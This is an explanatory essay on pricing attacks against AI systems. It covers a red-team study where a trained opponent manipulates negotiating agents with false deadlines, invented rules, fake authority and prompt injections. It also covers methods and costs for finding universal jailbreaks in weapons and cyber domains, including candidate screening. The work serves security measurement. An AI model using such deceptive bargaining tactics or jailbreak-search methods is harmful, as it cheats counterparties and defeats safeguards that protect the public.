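Smart contracts are ordinary code, but the target can also be an AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates. An attacker may be able to talk such an agent into a bad deal, and would gain whatever the agent gives away. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *Profit is the Red Team* by training an opponent only on the money it made. They gave it no list of known attacks, and no judge read the conversations to decide whether it had broken a rule.

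The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the training changed only its prompt. A search program wrote three variants of each prompt, played them against the target, kept the four that earned the most on average, and repeated this for five rounds. Wang and colleagues then compared the winning prompt with the original over 20 new games each, for six target models and four economic games.

In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30. A deal leaves a total surplus of 40, and both players get zero if they don't agree. An opponent whose surplus is above 40 has therefore got the target to accept a deal worse than walking away.

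| Target model | Opponent's surplus before training | Opponent's surplus after training | Target's surplus against the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before training, the players split the surplus roughly evenly. The opponent made 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, but ordinary bargaining would have earned it 20.5, so *V* for the exploit is the difference, 44.5.

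GPT-5.2 looks like one of the hardest targets in the table, possibly because its average includes games that ended without a deal. The surpluses in its row add up to 26 instead of 40, which, if both figures come from the same games, is consistent with a deal in 13 of the 20 games and no deal in the rest. In those 13, the opponent would have made about 60 and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20, a worse deal than MiniMax-M2.5 accepted on average.

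Training raised the opponent's surplus in all 24 pairings of game and target. In one game, two players can jointly fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. The trained opponent got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the full 100. In a negotiation over renting a computer chip, training raised the opponent's average surplus against the same model from 29.10 to 60.26. The opponent valued the rental at 80, so after training it paid 20 or less on average for a rental that cost the seller 40.

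Some of the winning messages were prompt injections, but Wang and colleagues found that the opponent relied more on false deadlines, invented rules and claims of authority. In one message in the bargaining game, the opponent told the target that the scoring worked backwards, so the smaller share was really the larger one. In an auction, the opponent posed as a supervisor and said that any bid above 3 was invalid. A filter built to catch known jailbreaks could easily miss such messages, but selecting for profit finds them because it keeps any profitable tactic.

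Wang and colleagues also had each target model turn its worst games into a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. Every target then made a positive surplus in the bargaining game against the same opponent, between 1.55 and 9.30. Early results against an opponent retrained against the new prompt, which is a harder test, were good in most settings, though a minority needed further rounds of training.

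The amounts in these games are in units the researchers chose, and the surpluses exclude the cost of the search's tokens. The surpluses measure how much of the available money a target can be persuaded to give up. To get *V* in dollars, the owner of a purchasing agent would have to run the same test with the agent's real prices and spending limits.

### Bug bounties as a stand-in

Most software has no account balance that shows what an attack is worth. Xiao and colleagues say that pricing an ordinary software flaw takes speculative modelling of its downstream effects, its users and the cost of repair. One alternative is to use bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. BountyBench contains 40 flaws from 25 real software projects, with rewards from $10 to $30,485. Zhang and colleagues had eight agents look for, exploit and repair the flaws, with up to three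 attempts at each task.

In the search task, the agents used $1,175 worth of tokens and found flaws with rewards totaling $9,700. That total counts a flaw once for every agent that found it. Counting each flaw only once lowers the total to $5,825, still almost five times the token cost. Rewards also distinguish agents with the same success rate. The agents running Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each found one flaw in 40, but Gemini's carried a reward of $1,080 and cost $66 to find, while DeepSeek's carried a reward of $125 and cost $115.

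Bounties measure what an honest researcher earns. A reward shows that the organisation accepted the report as genuine and how much it was willing to pay, but not what a criminal could have made. Zhang and colleagues gave the exploit task no dollar value, and they note that the harm from attacks is harder to quantify. A bounty can be higher or lower than the criminal's gain. The Lunary flaw earned a reward, although a thief gains nothing by deleting projects. A reward of a tenth of the money at risk, on the other hand, is far less than a thief would take.

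A bounty indicates what an attacker could earn without attacking. Someone who could report a flaw for $2,600 gives up that money by exploiting it. If the attack would bring in $3,000 with an expected penalty of $500, reporting pays $100 more, so the bounty makes the attack unattractive without raising the cost of carrying it out.

### When there is no price to look up

Suppose an online shop's AI agent can read 50,000 customer records, and the owner wants to know what they are worth to a thief. The owner can list the ways a thief could make money from the records and estimate the value of each, because a single price would not be enough. The figures here are invented.

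| Way of making money | Assumption | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the list once | 2 cents per record | $1,000 |
| Defraud the customers | 1 in 500 loses $200 | $20,000 |
| Demand money from the shop | 10% chance that it pays $300,000 | $30,000 |

A thief who only sells the list makes $1,000, and one who manages all three expects $51,000. That range is wide, but it may be enough to tell whether the attack pays. If stealing the records costs $500, the attack pays for every thief. If it costs $200,000, it pays for none of them. At $10,000, whether it pays depends on who is attacking, and a more precise cost figure wouldn't settle the question.

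The owner should also check which guess the upper end depends on. An attacker who puts the chance of a payment at 50 percent instead of 10 expects $150,000 from the demand alone, and $171,000 in total. The victim's loss also affects the attacker's gain, because a shop that fears large losses from a leak will pay more to prevent one. Some buyers, such as a person looking for a former partner's home address, may value one record above the other 49,999.

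The method fails for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A jailbreak helps with only part of the work, so its value is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by what success is worth to the attacker. If the help raises that chance from 1 percent to 3 percent, the jailbreak is worth $200,000 to an attacker who values success at $10 million, and $20 million to one who values it at $1 billion. Evidence about laboratory work might narrow the estimate of the increase, but nothing comparable can narrow the estimate of what success is worth, because the attacker isn't planning to sell anything and may want the deaths for their own sake.

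Estimates of the number of victims don't help either, because they measure the victims' loss rather than the attacker's gain. The owner of the customer records could defend an upper limit on what they were worth to a thief by listing the ways the thief might get paid. Here an analyst can justify almost any upper limit, and so can place almost any cost figure above or below it. The analyst can still compare the cost with the attacker's budget. Someone who can raise only $20,000 can't afford a jailbreak that costs $200,000, whatever they believe the result is worth.

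## Estimating the cost to exploit from attack runs

A tester who attacks a system a hundred times has a hundred costs to work with, mostly from failed attacks. The same hundred attempts can produce a cost to exploit of $1.50 or $960, depending on what the tester counts and how they average it.

### What goes on the bill

Suppose an automated attacker tries 100 times to get an undeserved refund from a shop's AI agent, and 5 attempts succeed.

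| Item | Total | Per success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own tokens | $150 | $30 |
| Calls to the target | $100 | $20 |
| Judging whether each attempt worked | $50 | $10 |
| Replacing closed accounts | $200 | $40 |
| Supervision, 6 hours at $50 | $300 | $60 |
| Building the tool, 80 hours at $50 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Everything | $4,800 | $960 |

The attacker's tokens cost $1.50 per attempt, so a tester who counts only the five successful attempts reports a cost of $1.50 per success. Including the 95 failures raises it to $30.

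Calls to the target count toward the cost of an attack only if the attacker pays for them. If the attacker uses the shop's public chat window, the shop pays for its agent's tokens, and including them overstates the attacker's cost. Leaving them out understates it when the attacker jailbreaks a model through a paid interface.

An estimate that leaves out the cost of accounts does not reflect the effect of closing them. Two vendors with identical filters would get the same figure even if one closed an attacker's account after three suspicious messages and the other never closed any.

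The attacker pays for the tool once, so its cost comes to $40 per shop if they use it on 100 shops. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the report behind FAR.AI's dollar figures, assumes an attacker who already has the tooling. According to the report, the figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate what an attack would cost anyone else.

Judging whether an attempt worked can be free or very expensive. The refund thief knows it worked when the money arrives. Someone who wants a reusable jailbreak has to show that it works reliably, which takes many more requests than getting it to work once. Timm and colleagues calculate that testing whether a candidate works more than 75 percent of the time takes 103 requests. A jailbreak that works exactly 75 percent of the time then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and one that works 85 percent of the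 time has an 80 percent chance.

A sensible attacker screens candidate jailbreaks before testing any in full. Suppose 1 candidate in 50 is good enough. Testing 50 candidates in full takes 5,150 requests. An attacker who first tries each one on 8 requests, and continues only with the 10 percent that do well, needs an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, or 875 in all. A tester who skips the screening would report a cost almost six times as high for the same jailbreaks.

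The judge can also be wrong. Timm and colleagues used language models to decide which responses counted as jailbreaks, and checked their verdicts against human labels on 600 responses. The automated judge missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. Misses alone would make a system look about 1.3 times as expensive to break as it is. False alarms make it look cheaper, and they matter most when real successes are rare. In 1,000 attempts at $1 each with a true success rate of 1 percent, a judge with these error rates would catch about 8 of the 10 successes and add about 23 false ones, so the apparent cost per success would be about $33 instead of $100.

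In the sample of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, the judge flagged two jailbreaks where the human reviewers found none. Counting those errors as successful attacks would produce a cost estimate for a breach that never happened. Timm and colleagues guard against this by counting a jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of 72 requests.

### Dollars, queries, operations and hours

The cost to exploit must be in dollars to go straight into the payoff formula, because the attacker's gain is in dollars. But a dollar figure goes out of date when prices change, and a free trial or a stolen access key can bring it close to zero even if the system stays the same.

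A count of queries, the messages that reach the target, doesn't depend on prices, and the system's owner can see and limit them. But the count doesn't show how much work goes into each query. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that differ greatly in work per query. One pastes the harmful request into a ready-made template, such as a role-play. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of characters to the request and improves it step by step. At each step, GCG tries 128 variants of the string on a model whose internals the attacker can read. Both attacks count as one query per step.

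Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual pieces of arithmetic that a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. When a model with 8 billion parameters writes a 250-token reply to a template attack, it uses about 4 trillion operations. A GCG step with 100-token prompts uses about 210 trillion before the model writes any reply. The same formula shows how much judging can add, since a judge of the same size that reads 2,000 tokens uses 32 trillion operations, eight times as many as the reply.

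An attack's FLOP count doesn't depend on which chips the attacker uses or what they cost. But outsiders can't calculate it for a commercial model whose size is secret, and the count leaves out human work. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings in FLOPs carry over to dollars, up to a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. This holds only if the factor is the same for the attacks being compared. Suppose one attack takes 100 trillion operations on the attacker's own hardware at 1 cent per trillion, and another takes 20 trillion through a vendor at 10 cents per trillion. The first uses five times as many operations but costs $1, while the second costs $2.

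Expert hours capture the ingenuity that the other units miss. Xander Davies, who works on red teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how long his team takes to break a model, which he calls a "pretty rough metric". He says in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The team spent the 10 minutes on a public attack it already knew, so that figure excludes the time the attack took to invent. The team had also been doing this work for two years, so the figures are a poor guide to how long a beginner would take.

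### Ways to average the runs

Two runs of the same automated attacker rarely cost the same, because language models generate text partly at random. The cost of reaching a breach is therefore a random variable, *C*, and several numbers can summarise it.

- The *mean* of *C* is what attackers spend on average if each one keeps going until the breach.
- The *median* is the budget within which half of them succeed.
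- The *cost at share s* is the smallest budget *b* for which the probability that *C* ≤ *b* is at least *s*. At 50 percent this is the median.
- The *spend per success* is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

The median and mean cost of a successful attack can be very far apart. If 60 percent of runs succeed for $6 each and the rest are stuck on approaches that will never work, the median is $6 but the mean is infinite. The cost at which a given share of runs has succeeded is still usable, as long as at least that share succeeds. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes the equivalent for ability as the least expenditure that reaches a fixed score, which is finite only if the agent can reach that score. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a similar measure, the average computation used by the point where half the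 attacks have succeeded. This average is lower than the budget per attack at that point, because successful attacks stop early.

A defender who faces many attackers may care most about the small share who succeed at low cost. If 1 percent of attackers succeed within a given budget and 1,000 people are willing to spend that much, about ten of them will get in, even if the mean cost to exploit is far more than any of them could afford.

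The most common mistake is to average the cost of only the successful runs. Suppose a tester makes ten runs and stops each one at $20 if it hasn't succeeded. Four succeed, at $2, $4, $7 and $11, for a mean of $6. But the six failures cost another $120, so the tester spent $144 in total, or $36 per success. An attacker can't choose to make only the successful runs either. With a 40 percent chance of success per run, an attacker needs 2.5 runs on average at $14.40 each, which is also $36.

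The next table shows what the tester would have reported from the same ten runs with a lower cap.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total spend | Mean of successful runs | Spend per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 | $38 | $3.00 | $19.00 |
| $7 | 3 | $62 | $4.33 | $20.67 |
| $11 | 4 | $90 | $6.00 | $22.50 |
| $20 | 4 | $144 | $6.00 | $36.00 |

Cutting the cap from $11 to $4 halves the mean cost of the successful runs, even though the system hasn't changed and fewer attacks succeed. The spend per success also depends on the cap, but that dependence matters to a real attacker. Raising the cap from $11 to $20 added $54 of spending and no successes, so an attacker who can start again would do better to give up earlier. The $36 is the cost of this attack with this stopping rule, and anyone publishing such a figure needs to state the rule.

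Ten runs are also too few to estimate the spend per success precisely. With four successes in ten, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 17 to 69 percent. At $14.40 per run, the spend per success could be from $21 to $86.

Published figures can lead to the same mistake. *You will be outspent on tokens*, a blog post by the security company Pensar, cites Anthropic's figures for a search for unknown flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. The search cost about $20,000 for 1,000 runs, and the post gives a cost of about $50 per successful run. That would be the cost per success only if 400 of the 1,000 runs succeeded. If only one succeeded, the cost per success was $20,000.

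### When some or all of the runs fail

A run that ends without a breach is censored. A failure at $20 means only that a breach would have cost more than $20, if the run could have succeeded at all. Ignoring the six failures in the example gives an average of $6. Counting them as successes at $20 each gives $14.40, which is the average cost of a run, not of a breach. The cost within which a given share of runs succeed can be estimated only as far as the data go. In the example, 40 percent of runs succeeded within $11, and the median is known only to be above $20.

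If every attempt fails, the tester can't calculate the spend per success, but can still estimate an upper limit on the success rate and so a lower limit on the expected cost. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts at $5 each all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 0.3 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 0.3 percent and that the expected cost per success, $5/*p*, is above about $1,670.

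Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on *p* is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. The lower bound on the cost is then about a third of what the tester spent, so the $5,000 spent here gives a bound of about $1,670. To claim a lower bound of $100,000, a tester has to spend about $300,000 on attempts that all fail. Two systems with the bounds ">$1,670" and ">$16,700" may be equally secure, and the second bound may be higher only because its tester spent ten times as much. Timm and colleagues publish bounds of this kind for the models they could not break.

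The bound is easy to misread next to an ordinary estimate. Suppose a second system fails once in 1,000 attempts at $5 each. Its spend per success is $5,000, which looks more secure than ">$1,670", even though the tester broke only the second system. The second system's lower bound, calculated the same way, is about $1,050.

The bound also applies only to the average attacker. If *p* were 0.3 percent, about one attacker in twenty would still succeed within 17 attempts, for $85 or less.

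### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. Near-duplicate attacks break this assumption. Suppose the 1,000 failures consisted of 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and that the wordings of an idea either all work or all fail. The tester then has only 50 independent failures, so at the same confidence level, up to 5.8 percent of ideas could work. An attacker who tries each idea only once, at $5 per attempt, might expect to spend as little as $86.

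Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates among the successful attacks. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques both use divided by the number that either uses, leaving out any technique that every candidate shares. For *n* equally strong jailbreaks with an average overlap of *r*, their formula multiplies the estimated cost by

1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

If ten jailbreaks overlapped by one half on average, a cost estimate of $100 would rise to $550. Timm and colleagues reason that when ten jailbreaks are versions of one idea, the attacker has to find that idea, which is harder than finding any one of ten different ideas.

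Overlap between jailbreaks slows an attacker who works through ideas one by one, but the attacker in the paper's model draws candidates at random from a fixed pool and finds one of ten near-duplicates as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The correction for overlap also hides large differences between AI models. If 10 candidates in a pool of 1,000 succeed, the attacker needs about 100 draws on average before the correction and 550 after it. With 100 successes and the same overlap, the figures are 10 and 505. An AI model with ten times as many working jailbreaks would look only 8 percent cheaper to break.

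An attacker who learns also violates the assumption. Suppose a tester makes 50 runs of 20 attempts each, at $5 an attempt, and wipes the attacker's memory after every run. All 1,000 attempts fail, so the calculation gives a lower bound of $1,670. A real attacker who keeps notes might learn enough about the filter in 100 attempts to get past it, at a cost of $500. To detect this, a tester needs some long runs as well as many short ones, and has to treat each run as a single observation.

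### The cheapest attack

A successful test gives only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, subject to statistical error. Failed runs give a lower bound, but only for the method tested. If they show that method A costs more than $1,670, method B may still cost $10, and more failed runs of A would raise only A's bound. Treating $1,670 as the minimum cost of breaking the system therefore assumes that the tester used the cheapest method.

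That assumption has often proved wrong. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe a study of 12 recent defences whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks built to counter each defence got past them more than 90 percent of the time. Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them across so many candidates and requests would be too expensive, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Even with the same known techniques, combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer broke the weaker models far more often than random combinations did.

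### Letting a market find the price

Nobody can test every method, but a reward can attract people who know methods that the tester doesn't. Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security this way in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. This definition covers every method because it includes anyone, and a seller's asking price has to cover labour, tools and failed attempts as well as computing. In *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), including Schechter, later used the expected cost of finding a flaw to measure what they called security strength.

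Schechter's method sets an upper and a lower bound on a product's cost to break. If a company offers $100 for a flaw in a rival's product and someone sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same flaw for $100, so the rival product's cost to break is at most $100. For its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have an incentive to do so. The company then claims its product's cost to break is at least the reward.

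A high fixed reward overpays for flaws that are easy to find, so Schechter suggested starting low and letting the reward rise. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an example in which the reward for a security flaw starts at $100 and returns to $100 after each report. After 14 days without a report, it reaches $436. (Ozment writes that it rises by $1 a day, but the amounts match $1 an hour.) The company then releases the product and raises the starting reward to $250. Customers find four flaws, and after another 32 days without a report, the reward reaches $1,018.

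Competition keeps testers from waiting too long. If one tester can find a flaw for $300 and the next best needs $500, the first has to sell before the reward passes $500, or the second will sell the flaw instead. The buyer therefore pays somewhat more than the lowest cost. Ozment points out that this is an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. Auction theory can therefore help improve the scheme. For example, the buyer should attract as many testers as possible and keep their number secret, so that a group of them can't safely agree to hold out for more.

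The lower bound is weaker than the upper bound, because an unclaimed reward of $1,018 is evidence of security only if capable people have looked for flaws. Ozment notes that testers must first learn the product at their own expense and earn nothing if they fail, and that the company doesn't know how many testers there are. If a tester can find a flaw for $500 but sees a 50 percent chance that a rival will report it first, the search is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds $1,000. A reward of $900 could therefore go unclaimed even though the flaw costs only $500 to find.

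Like any bounty, the reward must also exceed what a criminal could earn from the flaw. Ozment admits that the information customers protect with a widely used product is almost certainly worth more than the reward, but argues that criminals struggle to turn access into money, so the reward may still be their best offer. Ozment considers the figure most useful for comparing products.

Some of Ozment's objections concern cheating. A tester can claim the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals before the company has repaired it. The company can withhold part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair, but this helps only when that part is worth more than the sale. An engineer at the company could also plant flaws for a friend to report. Honest reports can cause problems too, because a company that advertises a standing reward of $20,000 has to pay $200,000 if ten new flaws turn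 up in a month, and customers may take the ten repairs as a sign of poor quality.

A deeper objection is that repairs may not make the next flaw harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined records of software flaws and could not rule out that people find them at a constant rate over long periods. If so, a company could keep paying for reports without raising the cost to break its software. A tester would also have little reason to fear that a rival will find the same flaw, and so little reason to sell before the reward gets high. Ozment instead assumes that some flaws are easier to find than others, citing earlier work on software reliability.

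A market for jailbreaks would need a rule for what counts as a new flaw, since only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. Counting every rewording as new would make the vendor pay repeatedly for the same idea. But if rewordings don't count, someone whose rewording still works after the repair gets nothing for reporting it and may look for another buyer.

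## Two benchmarks that put a dollar figure on breaking an AI system

In April 2026, Fabraix's benchmark, ACE, put the mean cost of breaking the most resistant of six low-priced models at $10.21. Three months later, FAR.AI put the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's flagship model, at about $58. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the testers attacked different kinds of system, used different methods, and defined a breach differently, so they don't show that Grok 4.5 is almost six times as secure.

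### ACE: one attacker, six agents

In the benchmark that zachdotai announced on 5 April 2026, an autonomous attacker targets identically configured agents built on six low-priced models. The score is the attacker's average spending on tokens.

| Model | Mean cost to breach |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $10.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $1.15 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Small 4, Grok 4.1 Fast | below $1 each |

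Because every agent has the same configuration, differences in cost should come from the models, not from their tools or instructions. Haiku cost about nine times as much to breach as GPT-5.4 Nano.

zachdotai offers the figures as a basis for game-theoretic analysis of when an attack is rational. The announcement contains no worked case, but the payoff formula supplies one. Suppose a breach is worth $5 and carries no penalty. An attacker then gains $3.85 on average against the Nano agent and loses $5.21 against the Haiku agent, so only the first is worth attacking. If the breach is worth $50, the attacker gains $48.85 or $39.79, and both are. Anyone who stands to gain more than $10.21 can expect a profit from all six agents. The benchmark therefore separates these models only for breaches worth a few dollars, and an agent that can issue refunds or read customer records may offer an attacker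 far more.

The announcement doesn't define a breach. Getting an agent to reveal its instructions may be much easier than getting it to send money, and a model that resists one may not resist the other. Without a definition, an owner can't tell whether $10.21 is the cost of a breach they need to prevent.

The announcement also omits the number of runs, which determines how far to trust the averages. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, ten runs averaging $10.21 would be consistent with a true mean from $6 to $21, and ten runs averaging $1.15 with one from about $0.67 to $2.40. These ranges don't overlap, so ten runs per model would be enough to put Haiku ahead. With three runs each, the ranges would be about $4 to $50 and $0.48 to $5.60, which overlap, so the order would be uncertain.

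The announcement also doesn't give a budget cap or a rule for failed runs. If the mean is $10.21, either every run against Haiku ended in a breach or the makers assigned some cost to the failed runs, and the cost assigned to a censored run can change the mean a lot.

zachdotai calls the benchmark early work and expects the method to change, so the figures describe only the April version. The makers also have a commercial interest in it. Fabraix sells automated attacks on customers' agents, advertised as more than 1,000 strategies that adapt to the target in real time. When a customer on the website Product Hunt praised the product's "cost to jailbreak approach", the company recommended its article on ACE. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a seller of security tests benefits when agents look cheap to break, and outsiders can't repeat the test from the announcement.

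### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI describes its method in much more detail. In two rounds of testing in the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5. They started from 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each combination is a candidate jailbreak that can be used with any harmful request.

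The requests came from five domains, with 72 in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical information that is harmful in itself, and the other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Trying all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

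1. Each candidate carried 8 requests from the domain and went forward if at least 4 succeeded.
2. The survivors carried 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining candidates carried all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 75 percent counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage is lenient, so it rejects few good candidates. A candidate that works 75 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing, while one that works 25 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance.

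| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | From 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

This table includes jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the stronger claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. But random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and most of the jailbreaks it did find worked in only one domain.

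Gemini also resisted random search in biology. When Timm and colleagues sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97 percent of them before the model wrote anything, but it blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, attributes the contrast partly to developers having started with biology, since safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks the line between harmless and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

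The automated judge probably left some universal jailbreaks uncounted. It missed 23.6 percent of real successes in the human check described earlier. At that rate, a jailbreak has to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach the 75 percent pass mark. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that never failed would score about 67 percent on average and fall short. The misses can't be spread evenly, because expert guidance led to ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses weaken the evidence from finding none for Grok 4.5.

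This doubt applies less to Claude and GPT, because human reviewers read 100 responses each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreak that the judge had missed.

### From counts to dollars

The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are total spending on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying each figure by its number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,650 for Grok, with 63 jailbreaks, and $5,000 for Gemini, with 18. Gemini's figure is higher because the search found fewer jailbreaks and cost 1.4 times as much, but only the number of jailbreaks depends on how good the safeguards are.

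Chance also affects the counts. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of candidates that succeed put the average cost of breaking Grok between about $46 and $74, and that of breaking Gemini between about $180 and $440. Grok was therefore cheaper to break than Gemini in this test, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and can stop after finding it. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure for an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs a full test of 103 requests on those that succeed at least half the time. The attacker stops at the first candidate to pass the full test. The expected cost is

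*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, based on the tokens used and the vendor's prices.
- *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. Each candidate costs 8 attempts, and a survivor costs 95 more because the first 8 count toward the full test.
- *N* is the number of candidates. For each candidate *v*, *w*ᵥ is the chance of passing both the screen and the full test, and *W* is the sum of these chances. *N*/*W* is then the average number of candidates the attacker has to try.
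- *R* corrects for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea.

The values in this example are made up but roughly the right size. If each attempt costs 9 cents and 7 percent of candidates pass the screen, testing a candidate takes 14.65 attempts on average and costs $1.32. If *W* is 40 out of 1,000 candidates, the attacker tests 25 of them and spends $33. A redundancy factor of 3 raises the total to $99.

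The redundancy factor compares every pair of candidates:

*R* = Σᵤ Σᵥ *w*ᵤ*w*ᵥρᵤᵥ / Σᵥ *w*ᵥ²

Here ρᵤᵥ is the overlap between candidates *u* and *v*, measured as before, so a candidate's overlap with itself is 1. Candidates that always fail have a weight of zero and drop out. Suppose two jailbreaks each have a weight of 1 and an overlap of 0.8, and a third has a weight of 0.5 and no overlap with either. The sum over pairs is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 1.6 = 3.85, the sum of squares is 2.25, and *R* is 1.71. When all the weights are equal, *R* reduces to the earlier formula, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

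The full test in this calculation is also easier to pass than its size suggests. The pass mark would have to be about 85 successes for a jailbreak that works exactly 75 percent of the time to have the 5 percent chance of passing mentioned earlier. The cost formula sets the mark at 78, which lets such a jailbreak pass more than a third of the time. The modelled attacker therefore stops sooner and spends less than one who required 85 successes.

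For comparison, Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test.

| Domain | Grok, with screening | Grok, without | Gemini, with screening | Gemini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
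| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening makes the attack 5 to 11 times cheaper in the domains where the search succeeded, which can change a model's rating. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if the attack costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000, and strong above that. Screening lowers the rating of Gemini's safeguards against cyber misuse from strong to moderate.

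The choice of calculation changes which domain looks most exposed, and so which one a developer would fix first. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the table above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. The most likely reason for the difference is the redundancy factor, which would raise the cost sharply if the cyber jailbreaks were numerous but similar.

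### A lower bound shared by four models

When random search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues replace *W* with 3, following the rule of three, so an attacker with 1,000 candidates would have to try about 333 of them. The $14,200 figure comes from this substitution.

Twelve combinations of model and domain have this same lower bound: all five domains for Claude, all five for GPT, and biology for Grok and Gemini. The bound therefore can't show that Claude's safeguards against biological misuse are better than Grok's. It also doesn't seem to reflect what each vendor charges, since searching on Gemini cost noticeably more than searching on Grok.

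The $14,200 figure is also far more than FAR.AI spent on Grok. The random search on that model cost about $3,650 in total across five domains, and the usual rule-of-three bound, a third of that total, is about $1,220. The $14,200 must therefore be the projected cost of a more expensive search.

The projection appears to assume an attacker who gives nearly every candidate the full test. Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen from 0 to 30 requests, and the bound stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. Yet screening should save the most against a model that resists almost everything, because the attacker would drop nearly every candidate after 8 requests instead of 103. At the same price per attempt, that would cut the bound to about $1,100. The appendix doesn't explain why the bound barely changes.

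FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on which cost figures are compared. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but the two numbers come from different calculations. Within the screening calculation, the ratio for Grok ranges from 69 in cyber to 139 in chemistry. With a bound of $1,100, the ratio in chemistry would be at least 11.

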